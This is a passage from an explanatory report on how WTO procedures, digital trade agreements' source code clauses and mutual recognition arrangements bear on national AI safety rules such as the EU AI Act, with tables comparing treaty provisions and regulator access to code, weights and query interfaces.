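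This competition could weaken the pull towards a single standard. The ITU is open to all countries, so its standards could count as international too. If it adopted one test for AI agents and SC 42 adopted another, China and the EU might follow different standards and both claim the presumption. In a similar disagreement over olive oil, the United States objected that European rules followed a body dominated by Mediterranean producers, while the EU accused the United States of departing from Codex. The Six Principles discourage duplication, but no WTO body decides in advance which standard should prevail.

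Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and South Asia have little representation on SC 42. That probably doesn't stop its standards from being international, because the tuna ruling was about whether countries are allowed to join, not whether they can afford to send experts. The TBT Agreement excuses developing countries from using standards that don't suit their needs, but only in the rules they write themselves. A Kenyan developer that wanted to sell in Europe would still have to meet European rules based on a standard that Kenya may have had no part in writing.

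## What has the WTO done about AI rules so far?

So far, the WTO has mostly given governments a place to read and question each other's draft AI rules. No AI safety rule appears to have reached a WTO panel, and members haven't negotiated any common rules on AI safety. In *Artificial Intelligence and Trade*, a paper for a March 2026 meeting of parliamentarians, Benifei (2026) writes, "The WTO is not an AI regulator." Benifei, who was one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, recommends using the WTO's committees to deal with trade problems before they become disputes.

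### From notification to trade concern

A government that plans a technical regulation or a conformity assessment procedure must notify the WTO if the draft could significantly affect trade and does not follow an international standard. The notice states the draft's purpose and the products it covers, and the government must send it while the draft can still be changed. Other members can ask for the full draft and send comments. The government must take the comments into account, but it does not have to accept them.

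Ko writes that the TBT Committee decides whether an effect on trade is significant by considering the value of the imports, how much they might grow, and how hard it would be to comply. The committee encourages governments to notify a rule if they are unsure. In an emergency, a government can adopt the rule first and notify it afterwards.

If comments don't settle the matter, another government can raise a specific trade concern by presenting its objections to the whole committee. The regulating government replies, but nobody rules on who is right. If the objecting government dislikes the answer, it can raise the concern again at the next meeting.

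This process suits products better than services. Under GATS, members only have to report new laws that significantly affect services they have promised to open, and they can wait until the laws are adopted. Foreign governments may therefore get no chance to comment on a draft rule for models that customers use over the internet. The frontier AI laws in California and New York could also escape review, because the United States must notify the WTO of states' technical regulations but these laws may not meet the definition.

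### China's complaint about the AI Act

The EU notified its draft AI Act to the WTO in November 2021, about seven months after the Commission proposed it. In the notice, the EU described the draft as "the minimum necessary requirements" to protect people's safety and fundamental rights.

In March 2022, China raised a trade concern at the WTO (number 736). It asked the EU to narrow the definition of an AI system and to drop a power that let market surveillance authorities, the officials who check products on sale, see a system's source code. The EU replied that the definition had to be broad enough to cover future technology and that it drew on the OECD's definition. It also said that authorities needed the source code power to check high-risk systems, and that they would have to give reasons for each request.

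In November 2022 and at meetings in 2023, China also questioned the conformity assessment procedures and asked whether the penalties were proportionate. The EU answered that providers would follow the assessments set out in the relevant laws, and that the penalties were modeled on earlier laws such as the GDPR, its privacy regulation.

The table compares the draft that China criticised with the Act that the EU adopted in 2024.

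| China's objection | 2021 draft | 2024 Act | Did the text move China's way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI is too broad | Software made with any technique on a list that included statistical methods | Systems that infer how to produce outputs from their inputs, but not those that only follow rules written by people | Yes |
| Officials can see source code | On a reasoned request, if necessary to assess conformity | The same, but only if tests and documents have proved insufficient | Partly |
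| Conformity assessment | Self-assessment for most stand-alone systems; outside assessment for some biometric ones; existing checks for regulated products | The same basic structure | Hardly |
| Penalties | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover or €30 million for the worst breaches; 4% or €20 million for most others | Up to 7% or €35 million for banned uses; 3% or €15 million for most others | Down for most breaches, up for banned uses |

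The definition of AI changed most, but little of the change can be credited to China. European companies and governments had also complained that the draft would cover ordinary software. The final wording closely follows the OECD's revised definition, and the EU had told China from the start that it was working from the OECD's approach.

There is better evidence that trade law affected the AI Act's rules on access to source code, but through a digital trade agreement rather than WTO rules. *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes* describes internal Commission documents that Kristina Irion, a law professor, obtained through a freedom of information request. They show the Commission's trade department asking for changes to the draft, and the reason for restricting access was the digital trade agreement.

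Legislators added the duties for frontier models after the 2021 notice, so governments that read it could comment on hiring tools and biometric systems but not on tests for dangerous capabilities. Early notice has this drawback whenever a legislature heavily rewrites a bill afterward. If a government waits until the text is nearly final, other countries can see what they are objecting to, but legislators may no longer be willing to change it.

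### Other notices and complaints

Da Fonseca Azevedo estimates that by June 2025 members had notified more than 500 measures on digital products and raised about 50 trade concerns about them. AI laws are only part of this count, which also covers drones, 5G equipment and medical software. Da Fonseca Azevedo searched the WTO's database for words as general as "computer" and "digital" and classified the 3,859 results by hand, acknowledging that there may be mistakes.

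Even so, digital products drew roughly one concern for every ten notifications, a much higher rate than for products overall. For all products, the WTO had recorded 56,314 notifications and 846 concerns by November 2024, or about one concern for every 67 notifications. The two counts may treat follow-up notices differently, but the gap is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

Da Fonseca Azevedo read the committee's minutes and found that governments asked important questions but rarely examined them in depth or proposed technical solutions. Many then settled their differences in private, so outsiders can't tell who gave way. The committee could copy the WTO's food safety committee, which since 2014 has let governments ask for a facilitator, with deadlines and a final report.

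South Korea's AI Basic Act could well attract a trade concern at the WTO. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises American companies to check their compliance before launching there, especially if they use generative or large-scale advanced AI. It is unclear whether South Korea notified the law to the WTO or anyone has objected to it there.

China has continued to challenge EU digital rules. In June 2023 it raised concern 795, about cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements. The WTO's *New Specific Trade Concerns* (2023) lists no other member as supporting it.

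A proposed revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act would let the EU designate "countries posing cybersecurity concerns", partly on non-technical grounds, and exclude "high-risk suppliers" from 18 sectors. Feng (2026), in *China Raises Concerns Over EU Cybersecurity Act Revision and Industrial Accelerator Act*, reports that China objected to the revision at a WTO meeting in May 2026, arguing that the EU could not justify it on national security grounds. China's commerce ministry had already sent comments to the Commission in April and threatened countermeasures.

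China repeated its objections in the WTO's services council in June. It argued that the plan would break EU promises on market access and equal treatment, including for data processing (Kanth, 2026, in *WTO*). China also objected to limits on processing data remotely from a designated country. Such limits could affect a Chinese developer that runs its model on servers in China and sells access to Europeans.

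This dispute is about which suppliers Europeans may buy from, while concern 736 was about the requirements an AI system must meet. A Chinese developer could comply with the AI Act by changing its product or paperwork, but those changes wouldn't help it meet a restriction based on its home country.

### What ministers decided in 2026

The March 2026 ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, ended without an overall declaration or progress on reform. The World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) reports that the talks moved back to Geneva. Benifei had suggested better notice and consultation for major AI rules, covering services as well as products, but the reported results did not include this.

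Ministers also failed to extend a promise, first made in 1998, not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) says Brazil and Turkey blocked an extension to the end of 2030 that 164 members had accepted. The promise covered software, so now that it has lapsed, a government could try to charge duty on downloaded model weights unless another agreement prevents it. Such a duty would affect the price of foreign models but not the safety rules they must meet.

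Smaller groups of WTO members got further than the full membership. According to BusinessEurope's *14th WTO Ministerial fails to deliver key business priorities* (2026), 66 members, including the EU, decided to apply an agreement on electronic commerce among themselves for now. The agreement has no rule on source code, because negotiators left the issue for later. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) shows the resistance to making the agreement part of WTO law.

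By October the agreement had 67 participants, but opponents were still blocking its recognition. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026) reports that the United States criticised the WTO's director-general for agreeing to hold the agreement's official documents. The same General Council meeting ended without decisions on reform or on the lapsed promise about duties, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

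### Who can still get a binding ruling?

In December 2019, the US block on appointments left the Appellate Body with fewer than the three members it needs to hear an appeal. Its members finished a few cases they had already heard, including the one on plain tobacco packaging, but the Appellate Body has heard no new appeals since.

Trade lawyers call an appeal to the empty court an appeal "into the void". This blocks enforcement because WTO members can't adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, and without adoption the winner can't get permission to retaliate.

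Some members instead use arbitration among themselves through the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), which a group of them set up in 2020. The arbitrators are drawn at random from a pool of ten, and their ruling is binding. The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026) reports that Cambodia's entry in September brought the arrangement to 62 WTO members, which account for 60.4 per cent of world trade. The EU and its 27 countries make up 28 of the 62.

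China, Japan, Canada, Britain and Brazil also belong. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) does not list the United States, South Korea or India as participants.

If Canada or China won a case against the AI Act, the EU could not block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's defunct Appellate Body. It would have to change the rule or face authorised retaliation. If the United States brought the complaint, either side could block the ruling that way. The same is true of a European complaint about California's law or a Chinese complaint about South Korea's. The United States is outside the interim appeal arrangement, though it has perhaps the strongest commercial reason to challenge foreign rules on frontier models, since many of the leading frontier developers are American. It can also apply pressure outside the WTO, for example with tariffs.

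### Do complaints change laws without enforcement?

Governments seem to think complaining is worthwhile. Da Fonseca Azevedo cites research showing that notifications in WTO committees increased after dispute settlement stalled. This shows that governments use the committees more, but not that they get what they ask for.

The best figures on results come from the Council for Trade in Goods, which oversees the TBT Committee and also hears trade concerns itself. WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026) gives a total of 241 concerns between 1995 and May 2026. The governments that raised them reported 46 as resolved and 39 as partly resolved, together 35 per cent. For the other 156, they either said the problem remained or said nothing, so the true share could be higher.

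Those figures don't show why a problem went away. A government may have changed its rule for domestic reasons, or the complainant may have accepted an explanation. The council's concerns also extend beyond the product rules that the TBT Committee handles, so the council's success rate may not apply to AI safety rules.

The TBT Committee discussed 79 concerns at its meeting in November 2026. WTO's *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting* (2026) mentions progress on three earlier concerns. Britain, Australia and Canada reported progress over Indonesia's law on halal products, which suggests that a government can make some concessions without abandoning its law.

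Wider opposition doesn't guarantee a quick result. In June 2023, twelve governments raised or supported a concern about Ireland's plan for health warnings on alcohol. Ireland went ahead with its law. In 2025 it postponed the labels until 2028 because of worries about trade. By then, American tariffs were probably a bigger worry than the objections raised in the committee.

Complaints therefore seem more likely to change a rule's details or timing than its purpose. A government unsure how to define a frontier model might adopt a foreign suggestion, especially if its own companies wanted the same thing. It might also give developers more time or accept more kinds of evidence. Criticism from China or the United States at the WTO would be much less likely to make it drop a test for biological weapons risks.

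Notification is useful even if no government persuades another to change its rules. A Canadian company that makes hiring tools could read the EU's plans in 2021, six years before the company's duties are due to begin, and Canadian officials could study the draft while they worked on their own rules.

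## Do digital trade agreements limit what safety regulators can inspect?

The main WTO treaties have no rule on source code, the instructions programmers write for a computer, but several regional trade agreements do. Their clauses stop governments from making foreign companies reveal source code, usually as a condition of selling their software, with exceptions for some courts and regulators. The clauses can obstruct a safety regulator that wants to read a developer's code, but they probably don't stop it from testing a model or inspecting its weights, which usually matter more for frontier safety.

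The clauses are a response to forced technology transfer, in which a government makes foreign firms give up trade secrets in return for access to its market. In 2015, the software industry's lobby complained to the US government about draft Chinese security reviews that might require source code, and about Nigerian guidelines that would make disclosure a condition of doing business. Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns on intellectual property, reproduces the complaint.

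### Three versions of the clause

The CPTPP is a Pacific trade agreement whose members include Canada, Japan and, since 2024, the United Kingdom. The USMCA binds the United States, Mexico and Canada, and Global Affairs Canada publishes its text under the Canadian name, *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*. The EU–UK clause is in the *Digital Trade* title of their post-Brexit trade agreement.

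| | CPTPP | USMCA | EU–UK agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a government may not demand | Source code, as a condition for import, distribution, sale or use | The same, plus "an algorithm expressed in that source code" | Source code, whether or not a sale depends on it |
| Software covered | Mass-market software, except for critical infrastructure | All software | All software |
| Who benefits | Owners from other member countries | Owners from the other two countries | British owners in the EU and EU owners in Britain |
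| Exception for regulators | None in the clause, but they may order changes to code | A specific investigation, inspection, examination or enforcement action | Competition cases; public safety "with regard to users online" |
| Exception for courts | Orders in patent disputes | Judicial proceedings | Courts and administrative tribunals |

All three agreements also have security exceptions, and general exceptions for aims such as protecting human life. A government that relies on a general exception must prove that its demand was necessary, much as it would under GATS.

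Regulators in CPTPP countries may have another defence. In Thư Viện Pháp Luật's *Hiệp định TPP* (2015), a Vietnamese legal publisher's copy of the text, the whole e-commerce chapter excludes information that a government holds and measures for collecting it. The UK Government's *UK-Australia Free Trade Agreement* expressly applies the same exclusion to its source code article. A regulator could argue that code it collects for an inspection is government information. But that reading would exempt almost any code a government demanded for itself, so a tribunal would probably interpret the exclusion more narrowly.

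The Canadian developer from the earlier examples has different protection in each market. Canada could invoke the USMCA against an American demand for source code and the CPTPP against a Japanese or British one. The EU's 2016 trade agreement with Canada has no source code clause, so Canada would have nothing similar to cite against an EU demand.

### Four requests from a regulator

The table covers four things a safety regulator might ask for when examining a foreign developer's frontier model before release. Its answers are judgements, because no trade tribunal appears to have interpreted a source code clause.

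| Request | CPTPP | USMCA | EU–UK agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | Probably allowed | Probably allowed for a specific examination | Forbidden unless an exception applies |
| Model weights | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| Query access | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Safety report | Allowed | Allowed, unless it must reproduce protected algorithms | Allowed |

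Training code is source code, but the CPTPP and the USMCA forbid governments from demanding source code only when handing it over is a condition for selling or using that same software, or a product that contains it. The developer doesn't sell its training code, and the finished model doesn't contain it, so a demand for it appears to fall outside the ban. A tribunal might find this reading too literal, because a regulator that blocked a model's release until it got the code would be doing much the same thing the clause is meant to prevent. A demand for the software that runs the model for customers is easier to challenge, because that software is part of what they pay for.

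If the USMCA clause did apply, its exception would suit a regulator that had chosen one model to examine, but would be a poor fit for a law requiring every developer to deposit its code in advance.

The EU–UK ban applies even without a sale, so a British regulator that wanted a French developer's training code would need an exception. The exception for the safety of "users online" fits a chatbot that harms the people who talk to it. It is a weaker basis for investigating whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, since the victims might never have used the model. In that case, the regulator would have to rely on the general or security exceptions.

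**Weights** are harder to classify. Irion's *Algorithms Off-limits?* (2022) notes that none of these agreements defines source code, and starts from the dictionary meaning, "a program in a source language". Weights don't fit that meaning well, because nobody writes them in a programming language or can read them as instructions. They don't fit the USMCA's definition of an algorithm well either, because it requires "a defined sequence of steps" and weights are the numbers a computer uses when it carries out the steps. They are more like compiled software, the machine-readable version of a program, but the clauses don't mention compiled software.

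A developer could reply that training is how modern software is written. Irion argues that machine-generated code can still be source code, and tribunals must also consider a treaty's purpose. If the purpose is to protect valuable technology, it would be strange to protect a few thousand lines of code but not the weights, which may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce. This is a serious argument, but to accept it, a tribunal would have to read "source code" well beyond its usual meaning. If the argument fails, the clause's safeguards against leaks won't cover the weights either, and the developer will have to rely on trade secret law.

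**Query access** lets a regulator send prompts to the model and study the answers. In an earlier study for German consumer groups, *AI Regulation in the European Union and Trade Law*, Irion (2021) concluded that requiring even such an audit by law would violate a source code clause unless an exception applied, on the grounds that the interface testers use to reach the model is made of source code. That seems to go too far, because people can use an interface without seeing its code, as they do at a cash machine. The argument would be stronger if the regulator asked for the interface's code. A regulator might also need the developer to build a special interface for testing, but the CPTPP expressly lets governments require changes to code that are necessary to comply with the law.

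A safety report describes risks, tests and safeguards in words. None of the clauses forbids a government from asking for one, so they don't affect the published frameworks in California and New York. Demanding a line-by-line account of the training method could raise a question under the USMCA, because the account might reveal an algorithm expressed in the code.

### How this affects the AI Act

The AI Act gives the European Commission wide powers to inspect frontier models. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents it has obtained are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate systemic risks. It can request access through an interface or other technical means, "including source code", and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It must give reasons for the request, and a developer that refuses can be fined.

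Bertuzzi (2026) reported in March, in *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*, that draft procedural rules would let the Commission inspect source code, weights and the infrastructure that hosts a model. The draft rules also set independence criteria for the experts.

Trade agreements do little to limit these powers over the leading developers. Most of those companies are American or Chinese, and the EU appears to have no agreement with either country that contains a source code clause. A British developer has more protection, because Britain could invoke the EU–UK agreement if the Commission demanded the developer's code. The Commission would then have to show that its request fell under an exception. The Commission would have a reasonable case, since Article 92 requires a reason for each request and the Commission would usually have asked for documents first. A request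 for weights or query access probably wouldn't need an exception.

### Do the clauses obstruct audits?

Critics worry most that the agreements will limit routine audits by independent experts. Irion points out that the exceptions serve courts and public authorities, mostly in individual cases. A law that made every developer open its code to an accredited auditor, or to academics and journalists, would need a general exception. Public Citizen (2025), an American consumer group, adds that regulators may struggle to justify an investigation if they can't see the code first, and that the USMCA allows redress only after harm. Its second point is too narrow a reading of the exception, which covers an "inspection" or "examination" as well as an investigation. Regulators in other fields inspect products and companies before anything has gone wrong.

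*AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy* (Jones, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains that testers who can only send prompts may miss faults they would find by studying a model's weights and internal activity, or the developer's training methods and data. A weak audit can also do harm by making people trust an unsafe system. On the narrower reading of "source code", the clauses don't cover most of the information these testers would need. But neither regulators nor developers can be sure that reading is right, so a cautious government may ask for less than the treaty allows.

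Defenders of the clause see less of a problem. *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, counts it among the agreement's most important commitments because it protects intellectual property from forced disclosure. CCIA (2025), which represents technology companies, argues that the USMCA's digital rules have proved flexible enough for governments to change their laws, and notes that other countries have put similar limits on code disclosure in their agreements. The adoption of these limits elsewhere shows that they are popular with trade negotiators, but not that they leave enough room for audits.

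Irion also questions whether the clause is needed between countries that don't force technology transfer. Copyright already protects software, and secret code can qualify as a trade secret. Nobody accuses the EU, Japan, Britain or the United States of forcing technology transfer, yet they put the clause in agreements with one another. According to Irion, they want a precedent for talks with other countries.

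The best evidence that a trade clause has weakened an AI law is still the European Commission's narrowing of source code access in the AI Act, and no country had to bring a case for that to happen. The narrowing affected external auditors as well as public authorities, according to *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes*. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give full public access* records that the Commission at first withheld some of its trade department's papers on the Act, arguing that they could help its negotiating partners at the WTO and elsewhere, and released more of them in 2024.

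Jones and colleagues would prefer to drop the source code clause and protect developers through trade secret rules. Failing that, they would define source code narrowly, state that interfaces fall outside it, and let private auditors as well as officials use the exceptions. Among newer agreements, India's deal with Britain explicitly leaves room for algorithmic accountability but its deal with the EU does not, according to Tech Policy Press' *How India's New Free Trade Agreement With the EU Limits AI Governance*. The article argues that the EU can still inspect Indian systems under the AI Act, while India can't inspect European ones. The clause legally binds both sides, but the EU has an advantage because it already has an AI law with inspection powers and a reason to defend them.

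### The American change of mind

The United States used to be one of the clause's main sponsors. In the WTO's e-commerce talks, it backed a ban on governments demanding source code, alongside Canada, the EU, Japan and others. China opposed the ban, although it also objected to the EU's power to see code under the AI Act. In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew American support for the ban and for rules on data flows, though the USMCA's source code clause stayed in force. The administration wanted to leave Congress room to decide how to regulate large technology companies.

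The chairs of the talks then narrowed the package to what most participants could accept. They presented their draft, *Electronic Commerce Agreement* (2024), as a basis for consensus. The text negotiators settled on that July left out source code.

The Trump administration has since gone back to seeking such promises from individual countries, including in agreements it obtained through tariffs. It does not appear to have revived the proposal at the WTO. The USMCA has been under review in 2026, and the *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* from ICPA, an association of trade compliance professionals, found no comprehensive American proposal on digital trade in published government text. It lists an AI side letter on source code and model weights as one possible result. That letter could matter more to regulators of frontier AI than the present clause. If it gave weights the same protection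 as code, a Canadian regulator would need an exception to inspect the weights of an American model.

### What the AI articles promise

Some trade agreements also contain articles about AI itself. Estimates of how many depend on what counts. Li and Tanita (2024), in *AI-Related Disciplines*, found five agreements with dedicated provisions by November 2023:

- the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) between Chile, New Zealand and Singapore;
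- Australia–Singapore;
- UK–Singapore;
- UK–New Zealand;
- South Korea–Singapore.

In IPS's *Shaping AI Rules Through Trade Agreements*, three UN officials counted 16 agreements that mentioned AI by January 2025. Fourteen involved economies in Asia and the Pacific, and nine of those had provisions specifically about AI. Singapore is a party to four of the five agreements on the earlier list. By contrast, Sekine finds that the EU does not promote AI governance through its trade agreements.

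The AI articles in the five agreements that Li and Tanita studied are only 150 to 350 words long, and none defines AI. Governments typically recognise that AI is useful, promise to promote ethical frameworks for it, and agree to share research and experience. The DEPA encourages them to consider explainability, transparency, fairness and human-centred values. The UK–Singapore agreement is more detailed and covers cooperation on bias, technical standards and algorithmic transparency.

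The agreements also encourage governments to take international frameworks into account, which could help their rules converge. But six of the nine Asia-Pacific agreements with dedicated provisions don't specify which frameworks. The other three, all with Britain, refer to the OECD's AI principles or the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum, neither of which provides a test for dangerous capabilities.

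These agreements are binding treaties, but their AI articles mostly require governments to make an effort rather than achieve a result. If a government promised to "endeavour" to promote ethical AI, another government could prove a breach only if the first had done almost nothing. A ban on demanding source code is much easier to enforce because it forbids a particular act.

No AI article in a digital trade agreement appears to have changed a country's AI law. Singapore published its model framework for AI governance in 2019, the year before it signed the DEPA, so the treaty probably followed Singapore's policy rather than shaping it. South Korea passed its AI Basic Act two years after signing its agreement with Singapore, but nothing in that agreement's AI article required the Act's compute threshold or risk assessments. PECC (2025), a Pacific policy network, has proposed extending the CPTPP's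 e-commerce chapter to AI governance. That would cover more countries, but it would do little for frontier safety unless they also agreed on what developers must test or what regulators may see.

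## Can countries recognise each other's AI safety tests?

Governments already accept each other's tests of radios, machinery and medicine factories, but none appears to have agreed by treaty to accept another's test of a frontier model. WTO law encourages such agreements but doesn't require them. Successful agreements have mostly been between regulators that had similar rules or had spent years checking each other's work, and such checking has only begun for frontier models.

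### A foreign laboratory or a foreign rule

Suppose the EU required every frontier model to refuse at least 99 per cent of requests for help with growing a dangerous virus, while Canada required 97 per cent. In the weaker form of mutual recognition, a laboratory in Toronto could test a model for the European market but would have to apply the EU's 99 per cent threshold. The developer would avoid a second round of testing, and Europeans would keep the protection they had chosen. In the stronger form, the EU would also have to admit a model that refused only 98 per cent of requests, because it was lawful in Canada.

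A finding of equivalence is more selective. If Canada also made developers check the identity of anyone asking advanced questions about viruses, the EU might decide that the two Canadian rules together protected people as well as its single stricter rule. It could then accept those two rules without accepting the rest of Canada's AI law.

The TBT Agreement covers the acceptance of foreign rules in Article 2.7 and of foreign test results in Article 6.1. Both duties are weak, because a government that isn't satisfied with the foreign system can refuse. Article 6.3 is weaker still, because it only encourages governments to be willing to negotiate recognition agreements when another member asks, and it lets them insist that any agreement help trade.

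Canada could probably win a case if the EU refused to consider its evidence, but it would struggle if the EU considered the evidence and was not convinced. No panel appears to have found a breach of either article.

Article 6.1 requires governments to take account of accreditation, in which an independent body checks that a laboratory is competent. In March 2024 the TBT Committee adopted guidelines on testing and certification. They note that international arrangements among accreditation bodies can help governments accept foreign results, according to *New TBT Committee Guidelines on Conformity Assessment* from ILAC, which runs one of those arrangements. But there appears to be no established accreditation for laboratories that test models for dangerous capabilities, so this part of the treaty doesn't yet help frontier developers much.

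A government has a better case if another country recognises some foreign certificates and unfairly refuses others. In a dispute over Ukrainian railway equipment, a WTO panel faulted Russia for not accepting certificates from Belarus and Kazakhstan, its partners in a trading bloc (The Moscow Times, *WTO Rules in Russia's Favor in Ukraine Trade Dispute*, 2018). The panel relied on GATT's rules about equal treatment, not on Article 6. It accepted that Russian inspectors had reason to fear travelling to Ukraine, but said Russia could have done the inspections elsewhere. An AI regulator would find it harder to cite the danger of travel, since it can test many models over the internet.

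### The liqueur that opened the single market

The EU's strong form of recognition goes back to *Cassis de Dijon* (1979), a case about a French blackcurrant liqueur. German law required fruit liqueurs to contain at least 25 per cent alcohol, and this one had between 15 and 20. Germany argued that weak drinks could get people used to alcohol, and that consumers needed protection from unfair competition. The European Court of Justice answered that buyers could learn the drink's strength from its label. It held that member states should generally admit products lawfully made and sold in another member state. They could still refuse for reasons such as public health, if the refusal was proportionate.

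The ruling opened markets, but national officials often kept demanding their own tests. The EU passed regulations in 2008 and 2019 to make them justify refusals. A company could also enforce the principle in a national court, which could ask the European Court of Justice what EU law meant, but WTO members have no comparable system.

For more dangerous products, such as machinery and medical devices, the EU wrote common safety requirements rather than relying on recognition alone, and a certificate from one member state became valid in all of them. The AI Act follows the same approach. A government outside the EU that wanted its certificates accepted across the EU would probably have to adopt very similar rules first.

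### The agreement between the EU and the United States

In 1998 the EU and the United States agreed to recognise each other's tests and inspections in six sectors. In most of them, each side could name domestic laboratories to test products against the other's rules. An American laboratory could therefore certify a telephone for sale in Europe. The table shows the results.

| Sector | What happened | Main reason |
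|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | Worked | Laboratories could measure compliance with precise technical limits |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with each other) | Worked | The same |
| Recreational boats | Came into operation | The two sides could specify the checks fairly clearly |
| Electrical safety | Failed, and the EU suspended it | The American regulator insisted on approving laboratories itself |
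| Medical devices | Never became fully operational | The two sides approved devices in very different ways |
| Inspections of medicine factories | Failed at first, then worked from 2017 | Regulators spent years watching each other's inspections |

The electrical safety part of the US-EU agreement failed because the two systems assign responsibility for safety differently. American workplace rules require an approved outside laboratory to test much electrical equipment, while in the EU manufacturers can declare most such equipment safe themselves. Trade officials had agreed that the US would accept laboratories named by European governments, but the American regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), did not think its law allowed this. It wanted each laboratory to go through OSHA's own approval process, which removed most of the benefit of the agreement.

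The US and the EU aimed to rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had three years to assess European inspectorates, but it did not find them equivalent in that time, and the arrangement stalled. A 2012 American law made it easier for the FDA to rely on foreign inspections. From 2014, FDA staff observed European inspectorates as they audited one another, and European officials assessed the FDA. A revised agreement took effect in November 2017, and by July 2019 the FDA had recognised the inspectorates of all 28 countries then in the EU.

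The FDA still decides which medicines Americans may buy. It relies on Europeans only to check whether a factory works properly, which lets it send more of its own inspectors elsewhere. The arrangement still took 21 years, even though both sides gained something they wanted and had evidence of the other's competence.

### Switzerland and the Trans-Tasman arrangement

Switzerland had an easier start because it had written many of its product rules to match the EU's. Under an agreement in force since 2002, Switzerland and the EU accepted each other's certificates for medical devices. In May 2021 a new EU regulation on medical devices began to apply, and on the same day the Swiss government ended talks on a wider treaty about how Switzerland follows EU law. Because those talks had failed, the EU declined to update the agreement to cover the new regulation.

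Swiss manufacturers then had to meet the same obligations as manufacturers in any other non-EU country, as Chambers' *Mutual recognition of medical devices between the EU and Switzerland* (2026) explains. For example, they needed a representative inside the EU. The agreement failed because it depended on continual updates, which the EU had made part of a larger political bargain. Nobody had found that Swiss devices were dangerous or Swiss assessors incompetent.

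On 2 March 2026 the EU and Switzerland signed a package to repair the agreement and update it across twenty product sectors, but it takes effect only after both have approved it (MedTech Europe, *EU–Switzerland relations*, 2026). The package includes the Council of the EU's *Amending Protocol to the Agreement* (2026), which changes the rules on certificates, and a separate institutional protocol. It also provides for arbitration, with a role for the European Court where a dispute depends on EU law, so Switzerland is accepting more legal supervision in return for more reliable access.

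Australia and New Zealand have achieved the strong form of recognition without a court above both countries. Since 1998, shops in each country have generally been able to sell any product that can lawfully be sold in the other, even if it doesn't meet their own country's product rules. The two countries have similar legal systems, and their regulators know each other well. If a product raises a new threat to health, safety or the environment, either government can exempt it for up to twelve months while ministers look for a lasting solution.

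But the Trans-Tasman arrangement leaves out medicines and medical devices. Australia and New Zealand planned a joint regulator for them but abandoned the idea in 2014. So even very close partners have kept separate control over products whose failures can kill many people, and they would probably want the same control over frontier models.

Frontier AI regulators are also much younger than the FDA was in 1998, and their methods are less settled. Countries could perhaps soon recognise each other's measurements of a narrow property, such as whether a system keeps the required logs. For judging whether a model could help someone start a pandemic, the medicine inspections are a better guide, and they suggest that regulators should start by watching each other work.

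### Who may certify for the AI Act

*Article 39* of the AI Act lets a body in another country do the work of a "notified body", an independent assessor appointed by an EU government, if the EU has an agreement with that country. The foreign body must meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies, such as independence and competence, or "ensure an equivalent level of compliance". *Recital 127*, in the Act's preamble, links this to the EU's commitments under the TBT Agreement and calls on the European Commission to pursue mutual recognition agreements.

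Under this weaker form of recognition, an assessor in Toronto would test systems against the EU's AI Act, so a system that met only Canadian law would not benefit.

The clause also matters to fewer companies than it might seem. The Canadian company with a hiring tool will assess its own system, so it needs neither a notified body nor a recognition agreement. Ko explains that a company selling a biometric system does need a notified body if it has not fully applied the European standards or common specifications. AI inside a medical device goes through the assessment that EU law already requires for the device.

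A recognised foreign body would review the provider's quality management system and technical documents, have full access to the training, validation and test data, and run its own tests if the provider's were inadequate. After issuing a certificate, it would audit the provider regularly. Ko points out that countries have not agreed on how much information an assessor may demand, which could make a recognition agreement hard to negotiate.

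No agreement under Article 39 appears to exist as of December 2026. The EU's trade agreement with Canada has a protocol on accepting test results for goods such as toys and machinery, but its list does not include AI systems. The delay to the high-risk duties has made an agreement less urgent. It would also be hard to judge whether a Canadian testing body is as good as a European one before the European ones are ready.

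Article 39 would not help with a frontier model, because it belongs to the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. No notified body certifies general-purpose models, and the AI Office supervises their developers directly, so a foreign assessor has no certificate to issue. For AI systems built on a company's own model, the Omnibus deal listed exceptions where national authorities stay in charge (Digital Watch, *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes*). A foreign laboratory might therefore have to convince more than one European authority.

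### Other routes for frontier models

The simplest route to recognition needs no treaty. The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to use qualified independent evaluators and does not appear to require that the evaluators be European. A developer can include a report from a Canadian or British laboratory in the file it sends to the AI Office, which then decides how much weight to give the report. The developer has no right to have the result accepted, but European officials can learn which foreign laboratories do good work.

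**Joint testing** could build that trust faster. In late 2024, the British and American institutes each tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and shared their findings. Around the same time, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a trial on Meta's Llama 3.1, using ordinary tests of knowledge and language. They found that small differences in method, or in how they hosted the model, could change the results. If experts can get different scores from the same model on an ordinary test, a regulator has good reason to ask for details before accepting a foreign score on a weapons-related test.

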